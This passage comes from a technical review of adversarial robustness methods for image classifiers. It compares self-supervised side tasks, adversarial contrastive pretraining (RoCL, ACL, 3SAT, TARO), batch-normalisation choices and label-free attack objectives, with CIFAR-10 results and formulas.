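Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, compared different ways of adding the side task to adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a rotated copy of each image for the side task, and tested them against 20-step PGD at several budgets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

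| Training | Clean | 3/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 85.46 | 72.09 | 44.69 | 34.60 |
| With side loss on unperturbed images | 86.59 | 73.69 | 44.51 | 33.89 |
| With side loss on perturbed images, attack uses classification loss only | 86.24 | 74.06 | 45.77 | 35.54 |
| With side loss on perturbed images, attack uses both losses | 84.61 | 73.33 | 48.11 | 38.76 |

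Adding the side loss on unperturbed images improved accuracy on clean and lightly perturbed images, but it did not help at the training budget and slightly reduced accuracy above it. Tests at small budgets alone would have shown only the improvement. Accuracy above the training budget fell further when Kucer and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. For networks trained at a length of 0.5 and tested at 1.0, the side loss lowered robust accuracy from 34.05% to 28.80%. In a similar experiment, the harm increased with the weight of the side loss.

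Using both losses in the attack gave the best result at 8/255, a gain of 3.4 points over the baseline. Jigsaw worked almost as well as rotation, with 47.57%, so the benefit doesn't depend on which side task is used. When the classifier instead learned from the rotated images as well, robust accuracy dropped to 36.60% and clean accuracy to 74.9%.

Pretraining added little. In a second run, adversarial rotation pretraining with Euclidean perturbations raised accuracy from the baseline's 44.01% to 45.91%, but pretraining with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations gave 43.70%. When Kucer and colleagues combined pretraining with the best side-loss arrangement, the results were 47.37% and 47.16%, compared with 48.11% from random initial weights. The abstract reports "no benefit in model robustness or accuracy" when self-supervision is part of adversarial training. This refers to pretraining, which doesn't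 help once the side loss is present, so it doesn't contradict the gain in the table.

### Why might a side task help?

The gain has at least three possible explanations. The side task may act as a regulariser, encouraging the encoder to learn features that are useful for more than predicting class labels. Pretraining may provide better initial weights. Finally, an attack that uses both losses may expose the network to more varied perturbations during training.

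Better initial weights are the most likely explanation for Chen and colleagues' results. Clean pretraining provided most of the robustness gain for Selfie and all of it for the other two puzzles. With it, fine-tuning reached its best result after 45 to 60 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 99. Pretraining with random noise instead of the attack worked about as well, giving 50.23% for Selfie and 51.25% for rotation. But initial weights can't explain the side-loss gain that Kucer and colleagues found, because those networks started from random weights.

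*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that an attack becomes harder as it has to succeed against more tasks at once. Its experiments also suggest that training on several tasks makes a network more robust to attacks on just one of them. The second result matters more for side tasks, because a test-time attacker needs to fool only the classifier.

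The last two rows of the table from Kucer and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of regularisation from that of the attack. Both networks were trained with a side loss on perturbed images and differed only in the loss used by the attack. With the ordinary attack, the side loss added 1.1 points at 8/255, not much more than the 0.7-point difference between the two baseline runs. Using both losses in the attack added another 2.3 points, so on these figures about two thirds of the gain came from changing the attack.

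Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar comparison and reached the opposite conclusion, that the rotation loss itself was the crucial component. When they retrained their network with an attack on the classifier alone, while keeping the rotation loss, it performed about as well. Their network had a different architecture and trained on all four rotations of every image, whereas Kucer and colleagues used one random rotation. The additional rotations may have made the side loss a stronger regulariser.

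The attacks may also have differed more than their descriptions suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues rotate the perturbed image itself, so a single perturbation has to raise both losses. The pseudocode of Kucer and colleagues keeps original and rotated images in separate batches, so the rotation loss has no gradient with respect to the images the classifier sees. If they ran the combined attack as written, it makes the rotation task harder without changing how the labelled images are perturbed. The 2.3 points would then come from adversarial training on the side task, not from more varied attacks on the classifier.

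### How much remains under AutoAttack?

An early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries up to late 2020, lists Chen and colleagues' ensemble of three pretrained networks at 51.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points below its PGD result. That is only 2.3 points higher than a single ResNet-50 from the Robustness library, which was trained with ordinary supervised adversarial training and scored 49.25%. The ResNet-50 also had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 87.03%.

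The comparison also suggests that Chen and colleagues had a weak baseline. According to Croce and Hein, the developers of the Robustness library had reported 53.29% robust accuracy for their network before it was tested with AutoAttack. No single network in Chen and colleagues' main experiments reached that figure under PGD. Both Chen's and Kucer's groups chose which networks to test by clean accuracy, which may not identify the most robust one.

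Later papers continued to report gains. In *Mixture of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), combining several side tasks raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 6.26 points over a PGD-trained baseline of 46.5%, again under PGD. In *GAT* (2023), Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues combined self-supervised tasks with tasks that use additional expert labels. With limited training data, they raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 11% to 42%, though the abstract doesn't name the attack. Their method also penalises sharply curved gradients and adjusts the task weights during training, so the gain is not due to the side tasks alone. They also judge the earlier methods of Hendrycks's and Chen's groups less competitive than data augmentation.

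*Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness* (2022) describes a different use, in which the tasks help undo an attack on the input after training. This raised an already robust network's accuracy under PGD from 63.9% to 65.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 89.7% to 87.7%.

There appear to be no published AutoAttack results for the rotation side loss, even from 2025 and 2026. The leaderboard's 54.92% for a 2019 paper by Hendrycks's group is for a different paper, on pretraining. For pretraining on puzzles, the ResNet-18 experiments by Fan and colleagues are a better guide than the three-network ensemble because they compare single networks. In those experiments, AP-DPE remained about two points ahead of supervised pretraining after adversarial full fine-tuning, and ACL, which uses a contrastive loss instead of puzzles, did slightly better than AP-DPE.

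## How does adversarial contrastive learning work?

ACL, which did slightly better than puzzle pretraining after fine-tuning, and RoCL are both adversarial contrastive learning methods. Both appeared in 2020, and many later methods modify one of them. The methods differ mainly in which views they attack and how strongly they pull clean and attacked views together.

### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of unlabelled images, 512 in both RoCL and ACL. The program makes two random views of each image, as in SimCLR, and uses PGD to perturb one or both of them to raise the InfoNCE loss. The attacked views join the training loss as positives, which are views of the same image that the loss pulls together. The program then updates the weights to lower this loss and discards the perturbations, since PGD computed them against the old weights. Qi and Shah call such methods "memory-free"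 for this reason.

To see how the attack changes the loss, suppose a view has one positive (the other view of the same image) and two negatives, A and B, and the temperature is 0.5. InfoNCE turns each similarity $s$ into $\exp(s/0.5)$ and divides it by the sum over all three candidates, which gives each candidate a probability of being the match.

| Candidate | Similarity before attack | Probability before | Similarity after attack | Probability after |
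|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Negative A | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Negative B | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.0 | 0.16 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the positive's probability. Before the attack it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8}+e^{0.2}+e^{0}}=-\log\frac{6.05}{8.27}\approx 0.31,$$

and afterwards it is $-\log(1.82/6.14)\approx 1.22$. Blind guessing among three candidates would give $\log 3\approx 1.10$, so the network now does worse than chance, and negative A has become the most likely match.

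The gradient of the loss with respect to each similarity shows how the attack gets there. If $p_+$ is the positive's probability and $p_i$ that of negative $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_+}=-\frac{1-p_+}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i}=\frac{p_i}{\tau}.$$

On the clean view, these gradients are −0.54 for the positive, 0.30 for A and 0.24 for B. At first, the attack increases the loss most by moving the view away from the positive, and moving it towards A helps only slightly more than moving it towards B. As the view approaches A, the gradient for A rises to 1.08, while the gradient for B reaches only 0.33. The attack therefore tends to push a view towards one wrong image.

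Training uses the same gradients in the opposite direction. After the attack, the pull towards the positive is 2.6 times as strong as on the clean view (1.41 versus 0.54), and the push away from A is 3.7 times as strong. An attacked view therefore influences the similarities much more than a clean view that the network already matches correctly.

### RoCL adds the attacked view as a second positive

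Kim and colleagues attack one augmented view, $t(x)$, and use the other, $t'(x)$, as its positive. Their attack takes seven PGD steps of 0.007 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, where the budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. The training loss then has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(t(x),\{t'(x),\,t(x)^{\text{adv}}\}\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(t(x)^{\text{adv}},\{t'(x)\}\big).$$

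In each term, the view before the braces is compared with the positives inside them, and views of other images serve as negatives.

With two positives, the formula adds their exponentials before taking the logarithm. One close positive can therefore keep the first term small, even if the other lies far away. Suppose the clean view in the example has a similarity of 0.9 to its clean positive and 0.3 to the attacked view. The first term is then about 0.25, less than the 0.31 for the clean pair alone. The second term compares the attacked view with a single clean positive, so no other positive can reduce its loss, which is 1.22 in the example.

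Kim and colleagues weighted the second term by only $\lambda=1/256$. In shorter runs of 500 epochs, robust accuracy ranged from 35.12% to 38.05% for weights between 1/16 and 1/512. The choice of positive in this term mattered more. Pairing the attacked view with the other augmented view gave 36.71%, while pairing it with its own unperturbed version gave 29.97%. A term with so small a weight should not have such a large effect, so the two terms may be on different scales in the code. The best weight also varied with batch size, which would fit that explanation.

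### What RoCL achieved

The full run took 1,000 epochs and 41.7 hours on two RTX 2080 graphics cards. In a linear probe on CIFAR-10, the RoCL-trained ResNet-18 reached 83.71% clean accuracy and 40.27% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Supervised adversarial training reached 81.63% and 44.50% in the same paper, and TRADES reached 77.03% and 48.01%. RoCL had the highest clean accuracy of the three and the lowest robust accuracy.

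With the adversarial linear probe, RoCL reached 47.69% robust accuracy, above supervised adversarial training and just below TRADES. Data augmentation alone doesn't explain RoCL's robustness, because the same augmentations lowered TRADES's robust accuracy to 42.71%.

RoCL looked even better against types of attack it was not trained on. With perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5, it kept 63.82% accuracy, compared with 59.26% for supervised adversarial training. When the limit was instead a sum of absolute pixel changes of 12, the figures were 76.17% and 55.74%.

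Some of these attacks were probably too weak. RoCL kept 77.35% accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack, almost twice its accuracy under PGD. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) later tested their own RoCL network in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*. Its accuracy was 38.98% under ordinary 20-step PGD, but fell to 32.47% when they restarted PGD five times with 40 steps each, and to 33.33% under Carlini-Wagner with the same restarts. Restarting thus found adversarial examples that the standard attack had missed, whereas extending a single run to 100 steps had lowered the accuracy of Kim's network by only half a point.

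Results for adversarial full fine-tuning also differ. Kim and colleagues measured 40.77% for their fine-tuned ResNet-18, less than the 44.50% they got by training from random weights. Fan and colleagues got 51.35%, and Yu and colleagues got 50.54%. Kim and colleagues' low figure is probably due more to the fine-tuning procedure than to the encoder.

Perturbations made without labels also seemed to harm networks trained with labels. Kim and colleagues used RoCL's contrastive loss to attack images, and the supervised adversarially trained network's accuracy on these images fell to 47.25%, close to its accuracy under a direct PGD attack. Doubling the budget did not lower accuracy further (47.42%), so part of the drop may have another cause, such as the random crops that the attack starts from.

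### ACL compares three arrangements

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, tested three ways to insert attacked views into SimCLR. "Adversarial-to-adversarial" perturbs both views of an image and pulls the two attacked views together. "Adversarial-to-standard" perturbs only one and pulls it towards the other, clean view. "Dual stream" keeps a clean pair and an attacked pair side by side, each with its own loss:

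$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(\tilde x_i,\tilde x_j;\,\theta,b)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(\tilde x_i+\delta_i,\tilde x_j+\delta_j;\,\theta,b_{\text{adv}}).$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$ are the two augmented views, and PGD chooses $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ to raise the second loss. Both terms share the weights $\theta$ but have separate batch-normalisation parameters, $b$ and $b_{\text{adv}}$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 makes the two terms count equally. Unlike RoCL's loss, this one has no term that compares an attacked view with a clean one, so the two streams affect each other only through $\theta$.

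Qi and Shah describe CLAE, which pairs a view with its own attacked copy instead of a second augmented view. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) also uses a view and its attacked copy as positives in its robust version of SimCLR.

Jiang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 with each arrangement, using five PGD steps per attack, and then fine-tuned the whole network for 25 epochs with TRADES. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, and robust accuracy is measured against PGD attacks.

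| Pretraining | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| Selfie puzzles | 80.05 | 49.83 |
| SimCLR without attacks | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| Adversarial-to-adversarial | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| Adversarial-to-standard | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| Dual stream | 82.19 | 52.82 |

Dual-stream pretraining raised robust accuracy by 3.46 points compared with starting from random weights. SimCLR pretraining without attacks raised it by only 0.61 points, so most of the gain depended on the attacked views. But when Chen and colleagues pretrained models on puzzles, clean images provided most or all of the benefit.

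The adversarial-to-adversarial version, which trained only on attacked views, barely improved on SimCLR's robust accuracy and lost almost three points of clean accuracy. Both versions that kept clean views in the loss did better. Selfie gained less than half a point here, compared with almost four in Chen and colleagues' own experiments, perhaps because TRADES made the baseline stronger.

On CIFAR-100, dual-stream pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.07% to 28.33%, compared with 24.75% for Selfie. The larger Wide ResNet-34-10 benefited less, with its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rising from 55.46% to 56.72%. Pretraining also made fine-tuning faster. The ResNet-18 reached 47.38% after one epoch, while a network starting from random weights needed 74 more epochs to reach the same accuracy.

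ACL's advantage grew when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network on a few labelled images, used it to produce pseudo-labels for the rest, and then ran adversarial training on all the images. With 1% of the labels, ACL reached 75.66% clean and 50.67% robust accuracy. The same procedure gave 53.54% and 37.75% with Selfie, and 41.88% and 30.46% without pretraining. With 10% of the labels, the three robust accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

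The large gap at 1% comes mostly from the pseudo-labels, which were correct for 86.73% of the training images with ACL, 46.75% with Selfie and 37.67% without pretraining. Features that work well on clean images would also produce good pseudo-labels, so this experiment is weak evidence of how robust the encoder was before adversarial training.

### Why clean and attacked images get separate normalisation

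ResNets contain many batch-normalisation layers. Each layer takes an activation $h$, subtracts the batch mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\hat h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

During testing, the layer uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training. If clean and attacked images pass through the same layers, these averages describe a mixture of the two.

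Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that mixing clean and attacked images in supervised training could reduce robustness. They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested it with 2,000-step PGD attacks targeted at randomly chosen wrong classes. Training on both kinds of image gave 20.9% robust accuracy, and removing the clean images raised it to 39.2%. When they kept the clean images but gave each kind its own normalisation layers, robust accuracy was 38.3%. They proposed that clean and attacked images come from two different domains, whose statistics a single normalisation layer can't represent well.

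Jiang and colleagues used separate layers for ACL, and this choice mattered more than any other in their experiments. After fine-tuning, the dual-stream network reached 52.82% robust accuracy with separate layers but only 40.10% with shared ones. For the adversarial-to-standard version, the figures were 52.11% and 35.60%. Pretraining with shared layers was worse than no pretraining.

A network with separate layers for clean and adversarial images needs a rule for choosing between them, since there is no way to tell at test time whether an image has been attacked. ACL uses the adversarial set for all images. With an ordinary linear probe, the adversarial set gave 79.76% clean accuracy and 30.31% robust accuracy, while the clean set gave 91.02% and 0.20% with the same convolutional weights. Training the classifier on adversarial examples raised robust accuracy to 44.22% with the adversarial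 set but only to 0.28% with the clean set. After adversarial full fine-tuning, the choice of starting set made little difference to robust accuracy, which was 52.82% with one and 52.36% with the other.

Later experiments cast doubt on the idea of two domains. Separate batch normalization layers differ in both their statistics, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and their learned parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* by training ResNet-18s with labels on both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy in percent. For models with two sets of statistics or parameters, it gives the accuracy with the adversarial set.

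| What is separate | Clean, 8/255 | 10-step PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 | 0.48 |
| Statistics only | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 | 10.64 |
| Scale and shift only | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 | 23.43 |
| Both | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 | 23.14 |

At 8/255, separating either part recovered most of the robustness that the shared network lost under AutoAttack. At 16/255, separate scales and shifts were enough, but separate statistics recovered less than half. In another test at 16/255, the group swapped the statistics during training, normalising attacked images with the statistics from clean images. AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, at 22.40% compared with 22.51%.

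Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network has two tasks, classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks, and that separate scales and shifts help it do both. They also found that attacked images shift the activations about as much as random noise of the same size does. These findings come from supervised training, so they don't prove that ACL's separate layers work the same way. ACL's two sets of layers differ in scale and shift as well as in statistics, so its results fit either explanation.

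Among the supervised networks, the shared one looked almost as robust as the others under ten PGD steps, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 7.03%.

### Should clean features move towards attacked ones?

RoCL's first loss term pulls the clean view and the attacked view towards each other with equal force. In the worked example, the attacked view has moved close to negative A, so pulling the clean view towards it also pulls the clean view towards A. But InfoNCE pushes the clean view away from A. Yu and colleagues call this conflict "identity confusion".

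One of their two remedies treats the attacked view as an "inferior positive". It replaces the similarity of clean vector $z_i$ and attacked vector $z_j$ with

$$\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z_i,z_j)=\alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,\mathrm{sg}(z_j))+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}(z_j,\mathrm{sg}(z_i)),$$

where sg means that the program treats a vector as a constant when it computes gradients. Both similarities have the same value, so $\alpha$ doesn't change the loss itself. It only determines how much of the movement falls to each vector. At $\alpha=0.5$ they move equally, and at $\alpha=0$ only the attacked vector moves.

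Yu and colleagues start training with a small $\alpha$ and raise it towards 0.5 as the distance between clean and attacked features shrinks. They reason that an attacked view becomes more like an ordinary augmentation once it stops resembling other images. When they kept $\alpha$ fixed, performance began to drop at values below 0.2. At $\alpha=1$, where only the clean vectors move, the encoder mapped all images to a single point. This collapse supports their claim that pulling clean features towards attacked ones can damage the clean features.

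The other remedy treats attacked views as "hard negatives" for other images. Each negative pair gets an extra weight of $\exp(s/\tau)$, so the closest pairs count most. In the example, the attacked view's pair with A gets a weight of 3.32, and its pair with B gets 1. Close negatives are often images of the same class, so the method also subtracts an estimate of the same-class share from the loss. That share has to be set by hand because there are no labels.

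Yu and colleagues added both remedies to RoCL and to AdvCL, which uses pseudo-labels. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD.

| Pretraining | Linear probe, clean | Linear probe, robust | Adversarial full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 83.84 | 38.98 | 50.54 |
| With inferior positives | 87.63 | 41.46 | 50.29 |
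| With hard negatives | 84.14 | 40.00 | 51.73 |
| With both | 85.69 | 42.96 | 52.95 |
| AdvCL | 81.35 | 51.00 | 53.35 |
| With inferior positives | 82.37 | 52.33 | 53.56 |
| With hard negatives | 81.34 | 52.61 | 54.07 |
| With both | 83.15 | 52.65 | 53.74 |

Combining the remedies improved RoCL by four points under the linear probe and AdvCL by less than two. Inferior positives had their clearest effect on RoCL's clean accuracy, which rose by almost four points. This fits the idea that pulling clean views fully towards attacked ones damages clean features.

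In a simpler test, Yu and colleagues separated the effect of a weaker pull from that of changing it during training. Their basic model used two clean views and one attacked view of each image. A fixed, smaller $\alpha$ raised clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% but left robust accuracy at about 50.2%. Adjusting $\alpha$ to strengthen the pull later in training raised robust accuracy to 51.37%, with clean accuracy at 79.46%.

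Much of the advantage on CIFAR-10 disappears under AutoAttack. With both remedies, AdvCL's linear-probe accuracy fell from 43.48% to 42.92%, and RoCL's adversarial linear-probe accuracy fell from 31.81% to 30.37%. Some gains remained on CIFAR-100, where AdvCL's linear-probe accuracy rose from 19.57% to 21.43%.

### Attacking the original image

Fang, He and colleagues (2025), in *3SAT*, start from ACL's two-part objective but change almost everything else in it. They replace InfoNCE with BYOL's distance between predicted and target vectors, so their method has no negatives. The clean part still compares two augmented views, $\tilde x$ and $\tilde x^{+}$. The adversarial part compares the original, unaugmented image $x$ with its attacked copy:

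$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{3SAT}}=\ell(\tilde x^{+},\tilde x)+s(t)\,\ell(x,x+\delta),\qquad s(t)=\max\Big(0,\frac{t-W}{K-W}\Big).$$

Here $t$ is the current epoch, $K$ the total number of epochs and $W$ the length of a warm-up without attacks. An image and its attacked copy look almost identical, so an encoder can match them early in training without learning anything useful. Fang and colleagues found that training collapsed when the adversarial part had its full weight from the start. The factor $s(t)$ avoids this by raising the weight gradually.

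Kim and colleagues found that using the original image instead of an augmented view to build the attack in RoCL raised clean accuracy from 83.71% to 87.96% but lowered robust accuracy from 40.27% to 36.60%. Fang and colleagues report gains in both with 3SAT. With a linear probe on CIFAR-10, 3SAT reached 89.14% clean accuracy and 49.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 78.08% and 45.17% for DynACL-AIR, an extension of ACL that was the best earlier label-free method in their comparison.

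The robust part of the training can apparently start late. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 24.96% without a warm-up, 28.04% with a warm-up of 200 epochs out of 1,000, and 27.14% with one of 800 epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 51.06% without a warm-up to 60.68% with the longest one.

3SAT also uses a single set of normalisation layers. With two sets, the adversarial one gave only 72.37% clean and 38.42% robust accuracy. Jiang and colleagues found the reverse for ACL. The results may differ because 3SAT's objective directly requires an image and its attacked copy to have matching features, while ACL trains the clean and attacked pairs separately.

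Attacking one image instead of two saves time. With five PGD steps, 3SAT needs about 14 forward or backward passes per training step, compared with 24 for ACL's successor DynACL. On one RTX 3090, the full run took 14.28 hours for 3SAT and 29.4 hours for DynACL. The reduction in time is proportionally larger than the reduction in passes, so other differences in the implementations probably contributed.

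Fang and colleagues report that 3SAT reached 93.55% clean accuracy and 66.79% accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial full fine-tuning. They compare this with 84.59% and 55.54% for the best supervised ResNet-18 they cite, and conclude that pretraining without labels is the better way to achieve robustness.

That figure needs independent confirmation. Full fine-tuning usually narrows the gaps between pretraining methods, as it did in Fan and colleagues' experiments, but here 3SAT's lead over DynACL-AIR grew from 4.6 points to 16.2. 3SAT's clean accuracy is also slightly above the 92.82% that Kim and colleagues measured for ordinary supervised training, so adversarial training would not have lowered clean accuracy as it usually does. The comparison table also appears to contain at least one error. It lists RoCL at 8.72% on CIFAR-10 with an adversarial linear probe, whereas Yu and colleagues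 measured 31.81%. The table gives the same 8.72% for RoCL's ordinary linear probe on CIFAR-100.

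## What should the attack maximise when there are no labels?

RoCL and ACL maximise the InfoNCE loss, while 3SAT maximises a distance between two feature vectors. The choice of objective matters because increasing a label-free loss may not cause misclassification, which an attacker with labels can optimise for directly.

### Four substitutes for the label

In most methods, the attack maximises the training loss, as the formulas collected by Qi and Shah show, but other choices are possible. In the table, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f$ the encoder, $z$ the vector used in the loss, $x^{+}$ another view of the same image and $x'$ a different image.

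| Objective | What the attack maximises |
|---|---|
| Full contrastive loss | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ of $x+\delta$, with $x^{+}$ as the positive and other images as negatives |
| Distance from a positive view | $d\big(z(x+\delta),\,z(x^{+})\big)$ |
| Distance from a fixed target | $d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f_{\text{target}}(x)\big)$ |
| Similarity to another image | $-d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x')\big)$ |

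The fixed target is a feature vector that the attack leaves unchanged, usually one computed from the clean image. It can come from the encoder under attack or from a clean teacher, as in DeACL, the method from *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning*.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, wrote attacks of the last two kinds as versions of PGD that work with any encoder:

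$$\text{untargeted:}\quad x^{k+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^k} d(f(x^{k}),f(x))\big),$$

$$\text{targeted:}\quad x^{k+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^{k}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^k} d(f(x^{k}),f(x'))\big).$$

An untargeted attack maximises the distance between an image's features and their starting point, in any direction, while a targeted attack moves the features towards those of a chosen image. The untargeted attack can't start from the clean image, because the distance there is at its minimum of zero and so the gradient is usually zero too. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore start from a slightly perturbed copy. InfoNCE avoids this problem because its negatives supply a gradient even when the view and its positive coincide.

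RoCL measures its attack against a second augmented view, but using the unperturbed version of the same view works almost as well. After 500 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues obtained 36.71% robust accuracy with the second view and 34.93% with the unperturbed version. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only 0.14 points.

### RoCL with four attack losses

Kim and colleagues also trained RoCL with four different losses in the attack. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with robust accuracy measured under PGD.

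| Attack loss | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (InfoNCE) | 83.71 | 40.27 | 9.55 |
| Squared error | 88.35 | 40.12 | 7.88 |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40 | 21.05 | 1.65 |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49 | 9.30 | 0.06 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss is the most effective, but they don't explain why the results differ. At 8/255, it beats squared error by only 0.15 points, and squared error gives 4.6 points more clean accuracy. The gap between squared error and cosine similarity is much larger and harder to understand.

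A lack of negatives can't explain the poor results, because squared error doesn't use negatives either. Small gradients also can't explain them, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value. Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' components, did much worse than squared error even though its gradient stays steady as the vectors approach each other.

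Squared error and cosine similarity differ in how they treat the length of a vector. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\|u-v\|^2=(\|u\|-\|v\|)^2+2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\,\big(1-\cos(u,v)\big).$$

If both vectors have length one, as in BYOL's loss, the two attacks should be identical. The 31-point gap therefore suggests that the squared-error attack used vectors of varying length. Such an attack can raise its loss by lengthening a vector without changing its direction, but RoCL's training loss does not depend on length. Squared error should therefore be the weaker choice for training, yet it worked better.

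DeACL successfully uses cosine distance from a fixed target as its attack objective, and 3SAT's loss also depends only on the cosine, so cosine similarity itself isn't the problem either. Both methods measure distance from the same image's clean features and train with a matching distance, whereas RoCL compares two different crops and trains with InfoNCE. This may partly explain the different results, but squared error worked in RoCL under the same conditions.

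An error in the direction of the attack would fit the numbers better. If the program raised cosine similarity instead of lowering it, the "attacked" view would become an easy positive. RoCL's main loss term can stay small when only one of its two positives is close, so the training signal to match the two clean views would be weaker. Both clean and robust accuracy would then be worse, as they were. This is a conjecture, and a training run that failed for another reason could produce similar figures.

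The near tie between InfoNCE and squared error suggests that the attack doesn't need negatives as long as the training loss has them. However, Kim and colleagues tested these four networks only with PGD, and RoCL's accuracy falls sharply under AutoAttack.

### Why BYOL and SimSiam are a special case

BYOL has no negatives in the attack or in training. Neither does SimSiam, a simpler relative in which both views pass through the same network. SimSiam has no slowly moving second network, and instead avoids collapse by treating one side of each comparison as a constant when it computes gradients. Its loss for a view $x$ and a positive view $x^{+}$ is

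$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ss}}(x,x^{+})=-\tfrac12\cos(p,z^{+})-\tfrac12\cos(p^{+},z),$$

where $z$ is the output of the projection head and $p$ is the predictor's output.

An untargeted attack on this loss moves the features of the two views apart, but not necessarily towards another class. If the attack shifts the encoder's features by a vector $\Delta$, a linear classifier's score gap between the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$ changes by $(w_y-w_j)\cdot\Delta$. With ten classes there are nine rivals, so the differences $w_y-w_j$ span at most nine dimensions. A ResNet-18 has 512-dimensional features, which leaves at least 503 dimensions in which the features can move without changing any of these gaps.

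This count shows that a large distance can be harmless, but not how often an attack misses, because features move more easily in some directions than others. A harmless large distance is less likely with InfoNCE, because its negatives pull the attacked view towards other images in the batch, most of which belong to other classes.

In *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) found that untargeted attacks work poorly for both SimSiam and BYOL. After adversarial pretraining on CIFAR-10, a linear probe's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 32.28% for SimSiam and 16.20% for BYOL, compared with 42.89% for RoCL. Under AutoAttack, BYOL's accuracy fell to 0.01%. The BYOL figures may be unusually low. They come from the group's own version of BYORL, a robust form of BYOL whose developers reported 37.88% with a larger ResNet-34.

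### How TARO chooses a target

Kim, Ha and colleagues proposed TARO (Targeted Attack for RObust self-supervised learning) to solve this problem. It moves a view towards a different image from the same batch, rather than away from the view's positive. The target should resemble the original and be ambiguous to the network, in the hope that the path towards it leads to a class boundary.

The score for a candidate $x'$ adds its similarity to the original and its entropy:

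$$S(x,x')=\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big)+H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(p'/\tau)\big),\qquad H(q)=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k .$$

Here $p'$ is the predictor's output for the candidate. TARO treats the components of $p'$ as class scores, and the entropy $H$ is high when they are similar in size. The program rescales the two terms to make them comparable, excludes the other view of the same image, and chooses the candidate with the highest score. The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign in the entropy, but the paper describes the rule as favouring high-entropy images.

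Let $x^{*}$ be the chosen image. With SimSiam, PGD looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ss}}\big(t_1(x)+\delta,\;t_2(x^{*})\big),$$

which makes the first view of $x$ as similar as possible to a view of $x^{*}$. TARO perturbs the second view $t_2(x)$ in the same way. Training then pulls the clean view and both attacked views together:

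$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TARO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ss}}\big(t_1(x),t_1(x)^{\text{adv}}\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ss}}\big(t_1(x)^{\text{adv}},t_2(x)^{\text{adv}}\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ss}}\big(t_2(x)^{\text{adv}},t_1(x)\big).$$

The target image determines only the direction of the attack and doesn't appear in the training loss, so training doesn't push different images apart as InfoNCE does. Choosing targets adds less than 5% to the training time.

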